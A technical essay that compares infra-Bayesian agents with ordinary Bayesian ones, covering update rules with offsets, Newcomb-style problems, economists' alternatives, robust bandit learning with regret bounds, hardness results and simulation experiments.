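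Keeping the weights without the offsets would be a mistake. Suppose member A gave the observation a probability of 50% and member B gave it 1%. B's remaining weights add up to only 0.01, so B would nearly always give the lowest value and therefore determine your choice, even though it came closest to ruling out what you saw. The offsets correct this if the excluded outcomes were good. If those outcomes would all have had a value of 1, B's value is at least 0.99, so A nearly always gives the lowest value.

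### When a predictor pays for the other branch

In counterfactual mugging, whether you would pay $100 on heads affects whether you would have received $10,000 on tails, even though seeing heads rules out tails. Suppose the set contains one environment for each forecast, and contradicting an environment's forecast earns Nirvana's infinite reward. The table shows each environment after you update on seeing heads, before rescaling.

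| Forecast | Weight on heads | Offset from tails | Value if you pay | Value if you refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | 1/2 | $5,000 | $4,950 | Infinite |
| You would refuse | 1/2 | $0 | Infinite | $0 |

Paying is worth $4,950 in the worst case and refusing is worth nothing, so you pay. If you had instead conditioned each environment on heads, the calculation would leave out the $5,000, and paying would be worth −$100 while refusing would be worth $0. An agent would then refuse even if it kept the rest of the infra-Bayesian machinery.

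In Parfit's hitchhiker, the weights matter instead. You are dying in a desert, and a driver whose forecasts are right 99% of the time will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her on arrival. Appel values dying at 0, surviving and paying at 0.4, and surviving without paying at 0.5. Once you are in the city, conditioning on your survival makes refusing look better, at 0.5 against 0.4. But survival has a weight of 0.99 under a policy of paying and 0.01 under a policy of refusing. If you keep these weights, paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

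This calculation uses a single distribution for each policy, so a Bayesian can do it too, as in counterfactual mugging. If a Bayesian lists a distribution for each policy, keeps the weights unscaled and adds the payoff from excluded branches, they will never want to abandon the original policy. This method is useful for any policy-dependent problem, whether or not the agent uses sets.

### What the update costs

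The infra-Bayesian update depends on payoffs, so it is not purely a revision of beliefs. Suppose yellow pays y, between $0 and $100, while a correct bet on red or black still pays $100. In the worst case, a plan to bet on red is worth $33.33 and a plan to bet on black is worth 2y/3. Black is therefore the better bet if yellow would have paid more than $50, and red is better if it would have paid less. Two people who agree about the urn and hear the same news can bet on different colours because yellow would have paid them different amounts.

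With ordinary probability, you can ask a forecaster for the chance of rain without telling her your plans. To give you her updated set, an infra-Bayesian forecaster would need to know what you stood to gain in the cases she has ruled out.

Payoffs also affect how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. For an agent with a prior over several sets, Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart of Bayes' rule. The agent updates each set separately and multiplies its prior probability by a factor that measures how much is still at stake. The factor is the set's value if every remaining outcome pays 1, minus its value if every remaining outcome pays 0, with the payoffs of excluded outcomes held fixed. If the set has only one member, this is the probability of the observation. If nothing the agent does from now on could matter under some set, the factor is zero and the agent stops considering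 that set.

Suppose you give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the urn holds exactly 30 balls of each colour, and 1/2 to the set that leaves the proportion of black and yellow open. You then learn that the ball isn't yellow. The update multiplies the weight of the exact hypothesis by 2/3, whatever yellow pays. It multiplies the weight of the set by 1/3 if yellow pays nothing and by 1 if yellow pays $100. So the same evidence raises the probability of the exact hypothesis to 2/3 if yellow pays nothing, but lowers it to 0.4 if yellow pays $100.

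The update also depends on what you would have done in the excluded branches. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a fair coin that you look at before saying "heads" or "tails". You don't know which of two environments you are in. One pays 1 if you name the side that came up and 0 if you don't. The other pays 0.5 on tails whatever you say. On heads, it pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose you look at the coin and see heads.

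| What you would have said on tails | Worst case of saying "heads" now | Worst case of saying "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

You should now say "tails" if you would have answered correctly on tails, and "heads" if you would have answered wrongly. An agent that never decided what it would do on tails has to work that out before it can update on heads.

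### What economists do instead

You need none of this with a single prior, as long as the problem doesn't depend on your policy, because choosing before you update then gives the same result as choosing after. Hanany and Klibanoff say that dynamic consistency then comes "for free". For example, suppose you settle on 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones, a split you have to make up. Betting on black then looks better both before the news (2/3 against 5/9) and after it (4/7 against 3/7).

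If you keep a set of probability distributions, updating it without reversing your earlier plans requires taking account of outcomes you have ruled out. Ellsberg's bettors prefer red if yellow pays nothing, and black if yellow pays $100. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, the two games are identical. A rule that considers only what can still happen must choose the same colour in both, so it breaks one of the two plans. Hanany and Klibanoff make this argument with an urn of 120 balls, and conclude that it rules out a large family of models in which agents plan by reasoning backwards from the last choice.

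If you condition every member of the set, you always bet on red, which reverses your plan for the game where yellow pays. Another well-known rule keeps only the members that gave the observation the highest probability. For "not yellow", that leaves only the urn with 60 black balls, so you always bet on black, which reverses your plan for the game where yellow pays nothing.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoided reversals by restricting which sets an agent may have. Roughly, for any two distributions in the set, the set must also contain the distribution that combines the first one's probabilities for what you'll observe with the second one's probabilities after the observation. The urn's set doesn't meet this condition. One member gives yellow a probability of 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for the ball not being yellow. Another gives red a probability of 1/3 once you know the ball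 isn't yellow. Combining them gives red an overall probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and other combinations give it a probability as high as 1.

If you enlarge the set to include all these combinations, betting on red is worth 1/3 and betting on black is worth 0, both before and after the news, even if yellow pays $100. You never reverse a plan, but only because you never plan to bet on black. The larger set also drops the one thing you knew for certain, that exactly a third of the balls are red. The restriction suits problems where the sets already have this form.

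Hanany and Klibanoff's own solution works for any set whose members all give the observation a positive probability. They apply Bayes' rule to only some members, and your earlier plan determines which. If you planned to bet on black, you drop every urn with fewer than 30 black balls. The probability of black after the news is then between 1/2 and 2/3, and you stay with black. If you planned to bet on red, you drop every urn with more than 30 black balls and stay with red.

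| Method | Yellow pays $100 | Yellow pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the original set | Black | Red |
| Condition every member | Red | Red |
| Keep the members that best predicted the news | Black | Black |
| Enlarge the set as Epstein and Schneider require | Red | Red |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's rule | Black | Red |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Black | Red |

Hanany and Klibanoff's rule depends on the plan, and sometimes on the options you turned down, so it isn't purely a revision of beliefs either. They show that this can't be avoided. If they add a suitable hedge to the options in their version of the two games, no member of the set can be kept in both.

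Their rule guarantees only that the plan you chose stays best. They prove that no update rule can always preserve your ranking of the rejected plans too, if the result must be an ordinary set of distributions judged by the worst-case rule with the same utilities. The infra-Bayesian update preserves that ranking because every plan that agrees with yours on the excluded outcomes keeps its value. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to it because it adds offsets, so the result is no longer an ordinary set of distributions. This mathematical advantage is small in practice, since an agent that follows its best plan rarely needs to know how the others rank.

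An agent can also choose a policy at the start and never update. It then never reverses its plan, and it makes the same choices as an agent that started with that policy and uses the infra-Bayesian update. But again, it has to compare a large number of policies. Updating lets an agent concentrate on the situations that can still arise, though it still has to do some planning for the others, because the offsets depend on how it would have acted in them.

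### Kosoy's own doubt

Kosoy has written that she isn't sure infra-Bayesianism's update rule was necessary. She was replying to a sympathetic account of the theory that presented the rule as essential. According to that account, she and Appel had to generalize sets of distributions until they found a good way to update them, and this made possible their guarantees for worlds too complex to compute. Kosoy wrote that the update rule is nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. She also thought it unclear how general the sets need to be. Her early results on learning pointed towards hypotheses even simpler than credal sets, while other parts of the theory seemed to work better with more general ones.

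She says the rule already appears in a 1993 article by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who state it in terms of preferences between options, without weights or offsets. Hanany and Klibanoff list that article among those whose rules reverse plans, but they mean the rule that keeps only the best predictors. Using that rule amounts to assuming that the excluded outcomes would have paid the maximum, which is true in the game where yellow pays $100 but false in the one where it pays nothing.

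The update therefore adds less to the case against ordinary probability than its place in the theory suggests. It answers the objection that an agent using sets must sometimes abandon a good plan for no good reason, but it doesn't give a Bayesian a reason to adopt sets. A single prior never had that problem in ordinary environments, and a Bayesian can do the same bookkeeping in policy-dependent ones. It also isn't clear that regret guarantees need the update, since Appel and Kosoy's 2025 work on regret bounds uses plain convex sets of distributions, with no offsets.

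## Learning how the predictor behaves over repeated encounters

If you meet the same predictor many times, you can learn how it responds to you without working it out in advance. Kosoy considers learning the proper test of a theory of agents. Her main argument for using sets of distributions is that they let a learner achieve low regret even if it never finds out exactly what the predictor is doing. People measure regret against different benchmarks.

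### What to compare the learner with

Suppose you play T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. One benchmark is the best single policy on some list, judged with hindsight. If fₜ(π) is what policy π would have earned in round t, your regret is

(max over π of Σ fₜ(π)) − your total payoff.

This is the benchmark of agnostic learning, and it requires no assumption about the world.

Infra-Bayesians assume instead that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, where each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every policy. Let V* be the highest worst-case expected payoff of any policy under the true hypothesis. Your regret is then

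T × V* − your expected total payoff.

This compares you with someone who knows the true hypothesis from the start but doesn't know which distributions in its sets nature will use, and so plans for the worst case.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) calls regret against V* a weaker notion of regret. Nature has to stay within the true hypothesis's sets, so the policy that guarantees V* earns at least that much on average in every round. The best policy in hindsight earns at least as much in total as that policy. Low regret against the best policy therefore implies low regret against V*, but the converse is false.

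For example, suppose slot machine A pays anything from 0.4 to 0.9 and slot machine B always pays 0.3, so V* is 0.4. Over 1,000 rounds, A happens to pay 0.9 every time, and you play A 200 times and B 800 times. You earn 180 + 240 = 420, which beats the worst-case benchmark of 400. But you would have earned 900 by always playing A, so your regret against the best policy is 480. A learner that only meets the worst-case benchmark may therefore miss much of the reward available when payoffs are better than the worst case.

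Your regret against a predictor also depends on whether you count how it would have responded to a different policy. Suppose you play Newcomb's problem repeatedly and always take both boxes, so the opaque box is always empty. If you hold the empty boxes fixed, taking only the opaque one would have earned you nothing, so you have no regret. If you allow for how the predictor would have responded, your regret is $999,000 per round. Regret bounds for adversarial bandits, the usual model of an unpredictable opponent, hold the opponent's moves fixed. In Kosoy's model, nature responds to the learner's choice, so V* for a perfect predictor is $1,000,000. The "weaker" benchmark is therefore more demanding here than one that holds the boxes fixed.

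### Trying policies one at a time

In a bandit problem, you choose one of several arms each round, like the levers of slot machines, and see only the reward from that arm. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change in any way between rounds. You can treat repeated encounters with a predictor as an adversarial bandit in which each arm is a policy. Each round, you commit to a policy before the predictor makes its forecast.

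The standard algorithm is Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It gives every arm a weight and picks arms at random, mostly in proportion to their weights. After each round, it divides the payoff by the probability of picking that arm, then multiplies the arm's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the result. The division corrects for how rarely some arms are picked. If the algorithm picks an arm 1% of the time and the arm's payoff is 0.5, it counts 50 when it picks the arm and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.5.

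Over T encounters with K policies, Exp3's regret against the best policy grows roughly as √(T × K × ln K). With two actions, each additional possible observation doubles the number of policies.

| Possible observations | Policies | Approximate regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 32 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 84,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 584,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,800,000 |

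You can't lose more than a million over a million rounds, so the bound says nothing about 20 observations.

These figures assume that the predictor foresees which policy Exp3 has drawn. If the predictor knows only the probability of each policy, Exp3 learns to take both boxes, like the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied.

Running Exp3 on policies is the blind trial and error that Kosoy objects to, since it ignores regularities in how the predictor responds. Suppose the predictor's behavior depends on your response to only three of ten observations. Then it distinguishes only eight kinds of policy, but Exp3 still treats all 1,024 policies as unrelated. Or suppose the predictor's response is a weighted sum of what you would do after each of 20 observations. Then 21 numbers, the weights and a constant, describe its response completely, but Exp3 would have to score more than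 a million policies separately.

Exp3 can make some use of hypotheses, though. Kosoy points out that a learner with a finite list of hypotheses can use one arm for each, if each round starts afresh. Each arm follows the policy with the best worst case under its hypothesis. If one hypothesis on the list is true, its policy earns at least V* on average, so Exp3's guarantee also limits regret against V*. With 50 hypotheses, the formula gives a regret of about 14,000 over a million rounds, however many policies there are. An old algorithm can therefore meet the infra-Bayesian benchmark if sets of distributions supply a short list of policies to try. With a long list it becomes slow again, because trying one hypothesis gives no information about the others.

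### Robust bandits

Kosoy's own proposal uses the outcomes of one arm to learn about the others. She called it the imprecise bandit, and Appel and Kosoy later renamed it the robust bandit. At the start, the learner knows the available arms, the possible outcomes, the reward for each combination of arm and outcome, and a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of distributions over outcomes. The adversary secretly picks one hypothesis as the true one. Every round then has four steps.

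1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn at random from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the payoff for that arm and outcome.

The adversary, like Murphy, represents whatever the true hypothesis leaves unspecified, and need not be a real opponent. It may choose differently each time the learner picks the same arm.

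In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day, and residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The hypothesis fixes the average total number of these trips, but not how they divide between the two roads. That division may depend on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The algorithm can learn the total from experience but may never be able to predict the division, so it looks for settings that work tolerably well however the traffic divides.

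Her algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what nature will do under it. Among the hypotheses its observations haven't ruled out, it picks the one with the highest worst-case value. It then plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining class. The learner earns about as much as it expected as long as the chosen hypothesis keeps predicting well, and switches to another hypothesis when it doesn't.

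Kosoy proves that IUCB's regret against V* grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on how many numbers it takes to specify a hypothesis, but not on the number of arms, which can be infinite. If a clear enough gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only as a power of log T. For some simple two-player games, this is much slower than Exp3's rate.

The result applies only when each set consists of all the distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain equations. You can say that the beach and cinema trips add up to some fixed average, but not that the predictor is right at least 90% of the time, because that is an inequality. Kosoy says she imposes this restriction only because it makes the bound much easier to prove, but also that some simple problems without it have provably poor bounds. She doesn't show that a computer could run IUCB in a reasonable time.

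### Measuring how hard a class is to learn

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory beyond these linear problems by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much a learner can lose while learning little from its observations.

The "fuzzy" version of the coefficient starts from a reference model of the world. The learner chooses probabilities for its actions, and an opponent chooses a mixture of hypotheses whose outcomes would be hard to tell apart from the model's. The coefficient is the learner's expected shortfall when both choose as well as they can. If it is large, the learner can keep choosing badly while seeing little evidence that would correct it.

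The opponent's limit is called "fuzzy" because the hypotheses must be within squared distance ε² of the reference model only on average, so individual ones may be further away. A strict limit would exclude a hypothesis at squared distance 2ε², but the fuzzy limit lets it make up half of the mixture if the rest fits the model exactly, and then half of its regret counts.

According to Kosoy and Pathak, the regret bounds cover robust linear bandits and tabular reinforcement learning, where actions change the state but the learner can see it and list all the possibilities. Like the earlier work, the theory addresses how many rounds a learner needs and doesn't give an efficient way to calculate its choices.

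### A learner that a computer can run

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with an efficient learner. The possible arms must fill a ball, which can have any number of dimensions (in one dimension, a ball is an interval), and the possible outcomes must also fill a ball. The payoff must be a weighted sum of the coordinates of the arm and the outcome, and the hypothesis can only impose linear equations on the arm and the average outcome.

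Another condition is transversality. In two dimensions, if the outcomes form a disc and a hypothesis is a line, the line must cut through the disc instead of just touching its edge. If it only touched the edge, a tiny error in the line's estimated position could make the set of allowed outcomes much larger or leave it empty.

The first algorithm is simpler, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). It divides the rounds into blocks and plays one arm throughout each block. It also keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome it currently treats as possible. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the algorithm plays that arm in the next block to learn more about it. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest worst-case payoff among the outcomes in the ellipsoid. If the block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges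 the ellipsoid.

Over a million rounds, each block would last 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average of 10,000 noisy outcomes is accurate to about 1/100. The loss from a block whose average falls inside the ellipsoid is therefore about 10,000 × 1/100 = 100, or 10,000 over a hundred such blocks. The loss from a block whose average falls outside could be as much as 10,000. But each such block makes the ellipsoid grow by a substantial factor, so their number increases only with the logarithm of the block length. The total loss is on the order of 10,000, which is T^(2/3).

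The improved algorithm uses blocks of varying length. After every observation, it measures how far the average outcome is from what it has already learned, and multiplies the squared distance by the number of rounds played in the block. When the result reaches 1, the algorithm updates the ellipsoid and chooses an arm again. A block can therefore last only a few rounds if the outcomes are far from what was expected, or much longer if they are close. The algorithm also penalizes outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of ignoring them. With these changes, the regret is of order √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds on the same rough scale.

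No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of robust linear bandits and already have that lower bound. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T after they gave it their notes. They also used language models to draft the detailed proofs in the appendix.

### Newcomb's problem as a linear bandit

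To write repeated encounters with Newcomb's predictor in this form, let the arm be x, the probability with which you take only the opaque box. Let the outcome y be 1 if that box turns out to be full and 0 if it is empty. You open the box whichever choice you make, so you always see the outcome. Your average payoff is

$1,000 × (1 − x) + $1,000,000 × y,

which is a weighted sum of the kind Kosoy and Pathak require. A hypothesis says that the average of y is α + βx, for some α and β that you don't know at first.

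| Predictor | Average of y | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | 0.01 + 0.98x | x = 1 | $990,000 |
| Knows x but not your random draw | x | x = 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Guesses by tossing a coin | 0.5 | x = 0 | $501,000 |

The linear case covers all three, even the predictor that knows x but not the draw. Bell and colleagues' learners end up with $1,000 against that predictor. A robust bandit learner keeps the same x for a whole block and records how often the box is full, so it can learn that the contents depend on x. However, it has to stick to the x it announces and not treat each draw as a separate experiment.

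Repeated counterfactual mugging also fits this setup. Let x be the probability that you pay $100 if the coin lands heads, and let y be 1 if you receive the $10,000 and 0 otherwise. Half of the tosses land heads, so your average payoff is −$50x + $10,000y. If the predictor foresees your choice perfectly, the average of y is x/2, so the best policy is again to pay every time. Kosoy has said that modelling this problem requires the infra-Bayesian version of a POMDP, with its hidden states. You avoid hidden states here by choosing a whole policy at the start of each round.

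The efficient algorithm doesn't cover Neal's predictor, which follows the majority of three simulations, because its probability of filling the box isn't a linear function of x. Kosoy's earlier theorem allows nonlinear functions of x, as long as the hypothesis is linear in its unknown parameters, but it comes with no efficient algorithm.

This success also adds little to the case against ordinary probability. For each x, every hypothesis in the table gives a single probability that the box is full, which leaves an adversary nothing to choose. Kosoy notes that with only one number to observe, her equations allow either a single average outcome or every possible one. So in this version of Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis either is an ordinary probabilistic model or expresses complete ignorance. An ordinary linear bandit algorithm could learn the same α and β, and its regret would also grow as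 √T.

The guarantee is not much use in so small a problem, either. If you count payoffs in millions of dollars and put this problem into Kosoy and Pathak's explicit formula, the bound on regret over a million rounds is about 20 million, far more than you could lose. The bound drops below the largest possible loss only after more than two billion rounds. Exp3 with two policies has a bound in the low thousands over a million rounds, if the predictor foresees which policy Exp3 draws. The linear algorithm may perform much better than its bound, but its theoretical advantage depends on having too many policies to try separately.

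### Where efficient learning stops

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that small extensions of their special case are NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of them would yield efficient algorithms for a large family of famous problems that most computer scientists think have none. (A simplex is a triangle or its counterpart in other dimensions.)

| Version of the linear problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Arms and outcomes both fill balls | Efficient learner, regret of order √T |
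| Arms fill a simplex | Exp3 on the corners is efficient |
| Outcomes fill a simplex | NP-hard |
| Arms fill a polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The equations may multiply the arm by the outcome | NP-hard |

Some of the hard cases look like natural descriptions of a predictor. If an encounter can end in several ways, the probability distributions over those endings form a simplex. With two endings, such as a full box and an empty one, the simplex is an interval, which is also a ball. With three endings, it is a triangle, which is not a ball.

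The set of policies is often a cube. With two actions and n possible observations, a policy consists of n probabilities, so the policies form an n-dimensional cube with 2ⁿ corners. The proof for cubes starts with the problem of dividing a network of n points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each corner of the cube corresponds to one division, and the bandit's best arm gives the best division. The learner would have to solve this problem even if it knew the true hypothesis.

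Ordinary Bayesian agents face that difficulty too. A predictor could pick a link at random from such a network, whose points stand for your possible observations, and pay you $1 if you would act differently after the two observations that the link joins. This is an ordinary probabilistic problem with one distribution for each policy, but even a Bayesian who knows everything about the predictor would have to find the best division of the network. Both kinds of agent therefore need problems with more structure than this one.

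Learning can also be hard even when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, each hypothesis specifies a group of k people, and the best arm under that hypothesis is to name the group, so planning is trivial once you know the hypothesis. But the adversary can show you the same network of acquaintances in every round, one in which everyone in the secret group knows everyone else. You get the full payoff only if you name k people who all know one another, so low regret would require you to find a clique, which is also NP-hard.

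None of these bandit problems carries a state from one round to the next. A predictor that retaliates for earlier rounds, or changes its methods after losing, needs a model with states. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds allow states that the learner can see. Kosoy also cites earlier work on games with visible states and finitely many actions, where regret grows as T^(2/3). But the infra-Bayesian encoding of a perfect predictor puts the forecast in a hidden state, and none of the robust-bandit papers gives an efficient algorithm for problems with hidden states.

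Kosoy thinks an algorithm with a good regret bound very likely exists for the hidden-state problems she uses to represent predictors, but it may take too much computation to run. She acknowledges that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even for ordinary POMDPs, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. An ordinary Bayesian agent faces the same obstacle. The robust-bandit results support Kosoy's claim that agents can learn with incomplete hypotheses, but they don't yet include an efficient learner for these hidden-state problems.

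### An agent that tests promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed an account of learning that uses neither sets of distributions nor a prior over environments. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions and estimates its reward from each. A hypothesis is a rule that selects an option in each decision and predicts its payoff, without having to describe the world. The hypotheses include every such rule that a reasonably fast program can carry out.

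The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher payoffs than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the payoffs in those tests fall short of the predictions.

Suppose the predictor in repeated Newcomb's problem foresees every choice, including those the agent makes to test a hypothesis. Whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000, it receives that amount. It always receives less than promised when it tests a hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000. The agent therefore comes to take one box nearly all the time, without needing to know how the predictor works or to decide whether its choice causes the box to be full.

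This approach can also reach the infra-Bayesian benchmark in the long run, without infra-Bayesian beliefs. In a robust bandit, consider a hypothesis that recommends the arm with the best worst case and promises slightly less than V*. The adversary can't make that promise fail on average, because it has to choose distributions from the true hypothesis's sets. If a fast program can find the arm, the agent must eventually earn about V* per round, even though it never represents a set of distributions.

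However, an agent could do badly for a million rounds and still satisfy this criterion, whereas a regret bound limits the loss over any stated number of rounds. Kosoy's complaint about trial and error also applies here, since the agent may learn nothing about one recommendation by testing another. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also prove that when several such agents play a game, they can settle on many different outcomes. As with reflective oracles, the theory doesn't determine which one they reach.

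## Comparing the two kinds of agent in computer experiments

Most work on infra-Bayesian agents consists of definitions and theorems. Aryal and colleagues implemented an infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with ordinary Bayesian learners. They call it the first proof-of-concept implementation and report that it does better than classical agents in the worst case.

The program handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and carry nothing over from one round to the next except the agent's knowledge. It therefore can't run Kosoy and Appel's encoding of a perfect predictor, because that encoding stores the forecast in a hidden state.

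### How the program stores a set and chooses

A set of distributions usually has infinitely many members, but a program only needs to store its corners. If a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected payoff of any bet on one toss rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same as that probability increases. Its lowest value is therefore at one of the two ends, so the program stores only those. For each corner, it keeps the weights and the offset used in the infra-Bayesian update. The update never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow as the agent learns.

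The list can be long at first, though. If you have probabilities for several hypotheses, the program averages them by combining every corner of each one with every corner of the others. Ten sets with two corners each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. If you have no probabilities, the program pools the corners, at most twenty in this case, and applies the worst-case rule to them. Aryal and colleagues restrict themselves to small collections of hypotheses and leave larger ones as an open problem.

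The program computes the worst-case payoff of each policy in a finite list, which includes some randomized policies. It adopts the policy with the highest one and draws an action from it. It then passes both the action and the policy to the simulated environment, so a simulated predictor can respond to the policy itself.

The first test checks the program against Bayes' rule. Both agents face two slot-machine arms with fixed odds, and they start with the same list of possible odds and the same uniform prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's set has only one member, so it has no worst case to consider. When the agents used the same random numbers, they made identical choices and had identical regret in all four versions of the problem. This is good evidence that the program works as intended, but it doesn't favour either theory, since both imply that the agents should match here.

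### Two arms with changing odds

In the second test, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the chance of getting 1 may change every round. The agent knows only that this chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2 because its worst case, 0.4, is better than arm 1's, 0.3.

Each Bayesian agent in this test starts out certain that the true chances lie at one particular corner of the permitted region. An agent that is certain the chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per round compared with pulling arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent does worst when the true chances are 0.7 and 0.4, losing 0.3 per round. Its worst-case regret is therefore lower, as Aryal and colleagues report.

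But a Bayesian who is certain of one corner of the region can't learn anything, so it is easy to outperform. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also pull arm 2, because the average chances are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. They answer that the limits on the odds don't determine which prior a Bayesian should adopt. That is true, but it is the old argument from Ellsberg's urn, and the experiment adds nothing to it.

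Exp3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, would have been a stronger baseline. Kosoy and Pathak point out that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to the kind of problem Exp3 was designed for. With two arms, Exp3's regret over a million rounds is at most in the low thousands. If arm 1 gives a reward 70% of the time and arm 2 gives one 40% of the time throughout, the infra-Bayesian agent has a regret of 300,000 over those rounds, because it never tries arm 1. Exp3 would also do nearly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the bad cases. Arm 2 gives an average reward of at least 0.4 per round, and Exp3's total can fall short of what arm 2 would give by at most its regret bound.

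Aryal and colleagues defend the agent's refusal to switch. Whoever controls the odds could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent pulls it. Exp3 would lose something to this trick, but its bound limits the loss.

They also acknowledge that their regret bounds "remain linear", so the loss can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. These bounds aren't directly comparable with the much lower √T bounds of the robust-bandit learners, because the benchmarks differ. Aryal and colleagues compare their agent with the best policy for the true environment, while the robust-bandit results use V*, the best worst-case payoff, which is 0.4 per round here. Measured against V*, the agent has no regret. It also started with the correct set, whereas a robust-bandit learner has to find out which of many sets is correct.

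### Newcomb's problem with the answer supplied

The third test has a predictor. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The predictor reads p, the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the agent's expected payoff is

$10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + $1 × (1 − p).

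Raising p, the probability of taking one box, from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by $10 × (2α − 1) − $1, which is positive when the prediction accuracy α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected payoff is $9 for taking one box and $2 for taking both. At exactly 0.55, it is $5.50 for every policy.

In the simulations, the program took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, and earned the best possible average. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and this accuracy. They say that there is nothing to learn in this setting, and the agent's beliefs never change. Because the accuracy is known, each policy has a single distribution, so its worst case is its expected payoff. A Bayesian who compares whole policies would therefore make the same choices.

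Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason", while an evidential decision theorist does so without a proper model of what causes what. A test that records only choices and rewards can't show this difference. They also report that their program finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, where it sometimes has to randomize. An agent that simply chose among policies with known payoffs would find it too. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied had a harder task, because they had to learn from their rewards.

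### A trap, and the price of avoiding it

The last test is the only one in which the infra-Bayesian agent both learns something and faces a worst case. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000.

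The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. Some of them are greedy, always pulling the arm with the highest expected payoff, and others use Thompson sampling. In mostly risky conditions, 99% of worlds are risky. The right prior gives a risky world a probability of 99%, and the wrong prior gives it 1%. In mostly safe conditions, 1% of worlds are risky, and the Bayesian agents have the right prior of 1%.

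| Conditions | Agent | Median regret | Regret at the 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian, right prior | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling, right prior | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian, wrong prior | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling, wrong prior | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
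| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| Mostly safe | Greedy Bayesian, right prior | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Mostly safe | Thompson sampling, right prior | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The trapped arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the expected regret. In the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once, and the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than sixty times. This Bayesian gets almost no evidence that the world is risky until a catastrophe happens. A single catastrophe would be enough to teach it, because no pull in a safe world loses 1,000.

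The wrong prior, which Aryal and colleagues call "severely misspecified", still gives risky worlds a probability of 1%, so it does contain the truth. The Bayesian agent fails here because it is badly wrong about how common risky worlds are, which is a different fault from the one Kosoy and Appel attribute to Bayesian agents.

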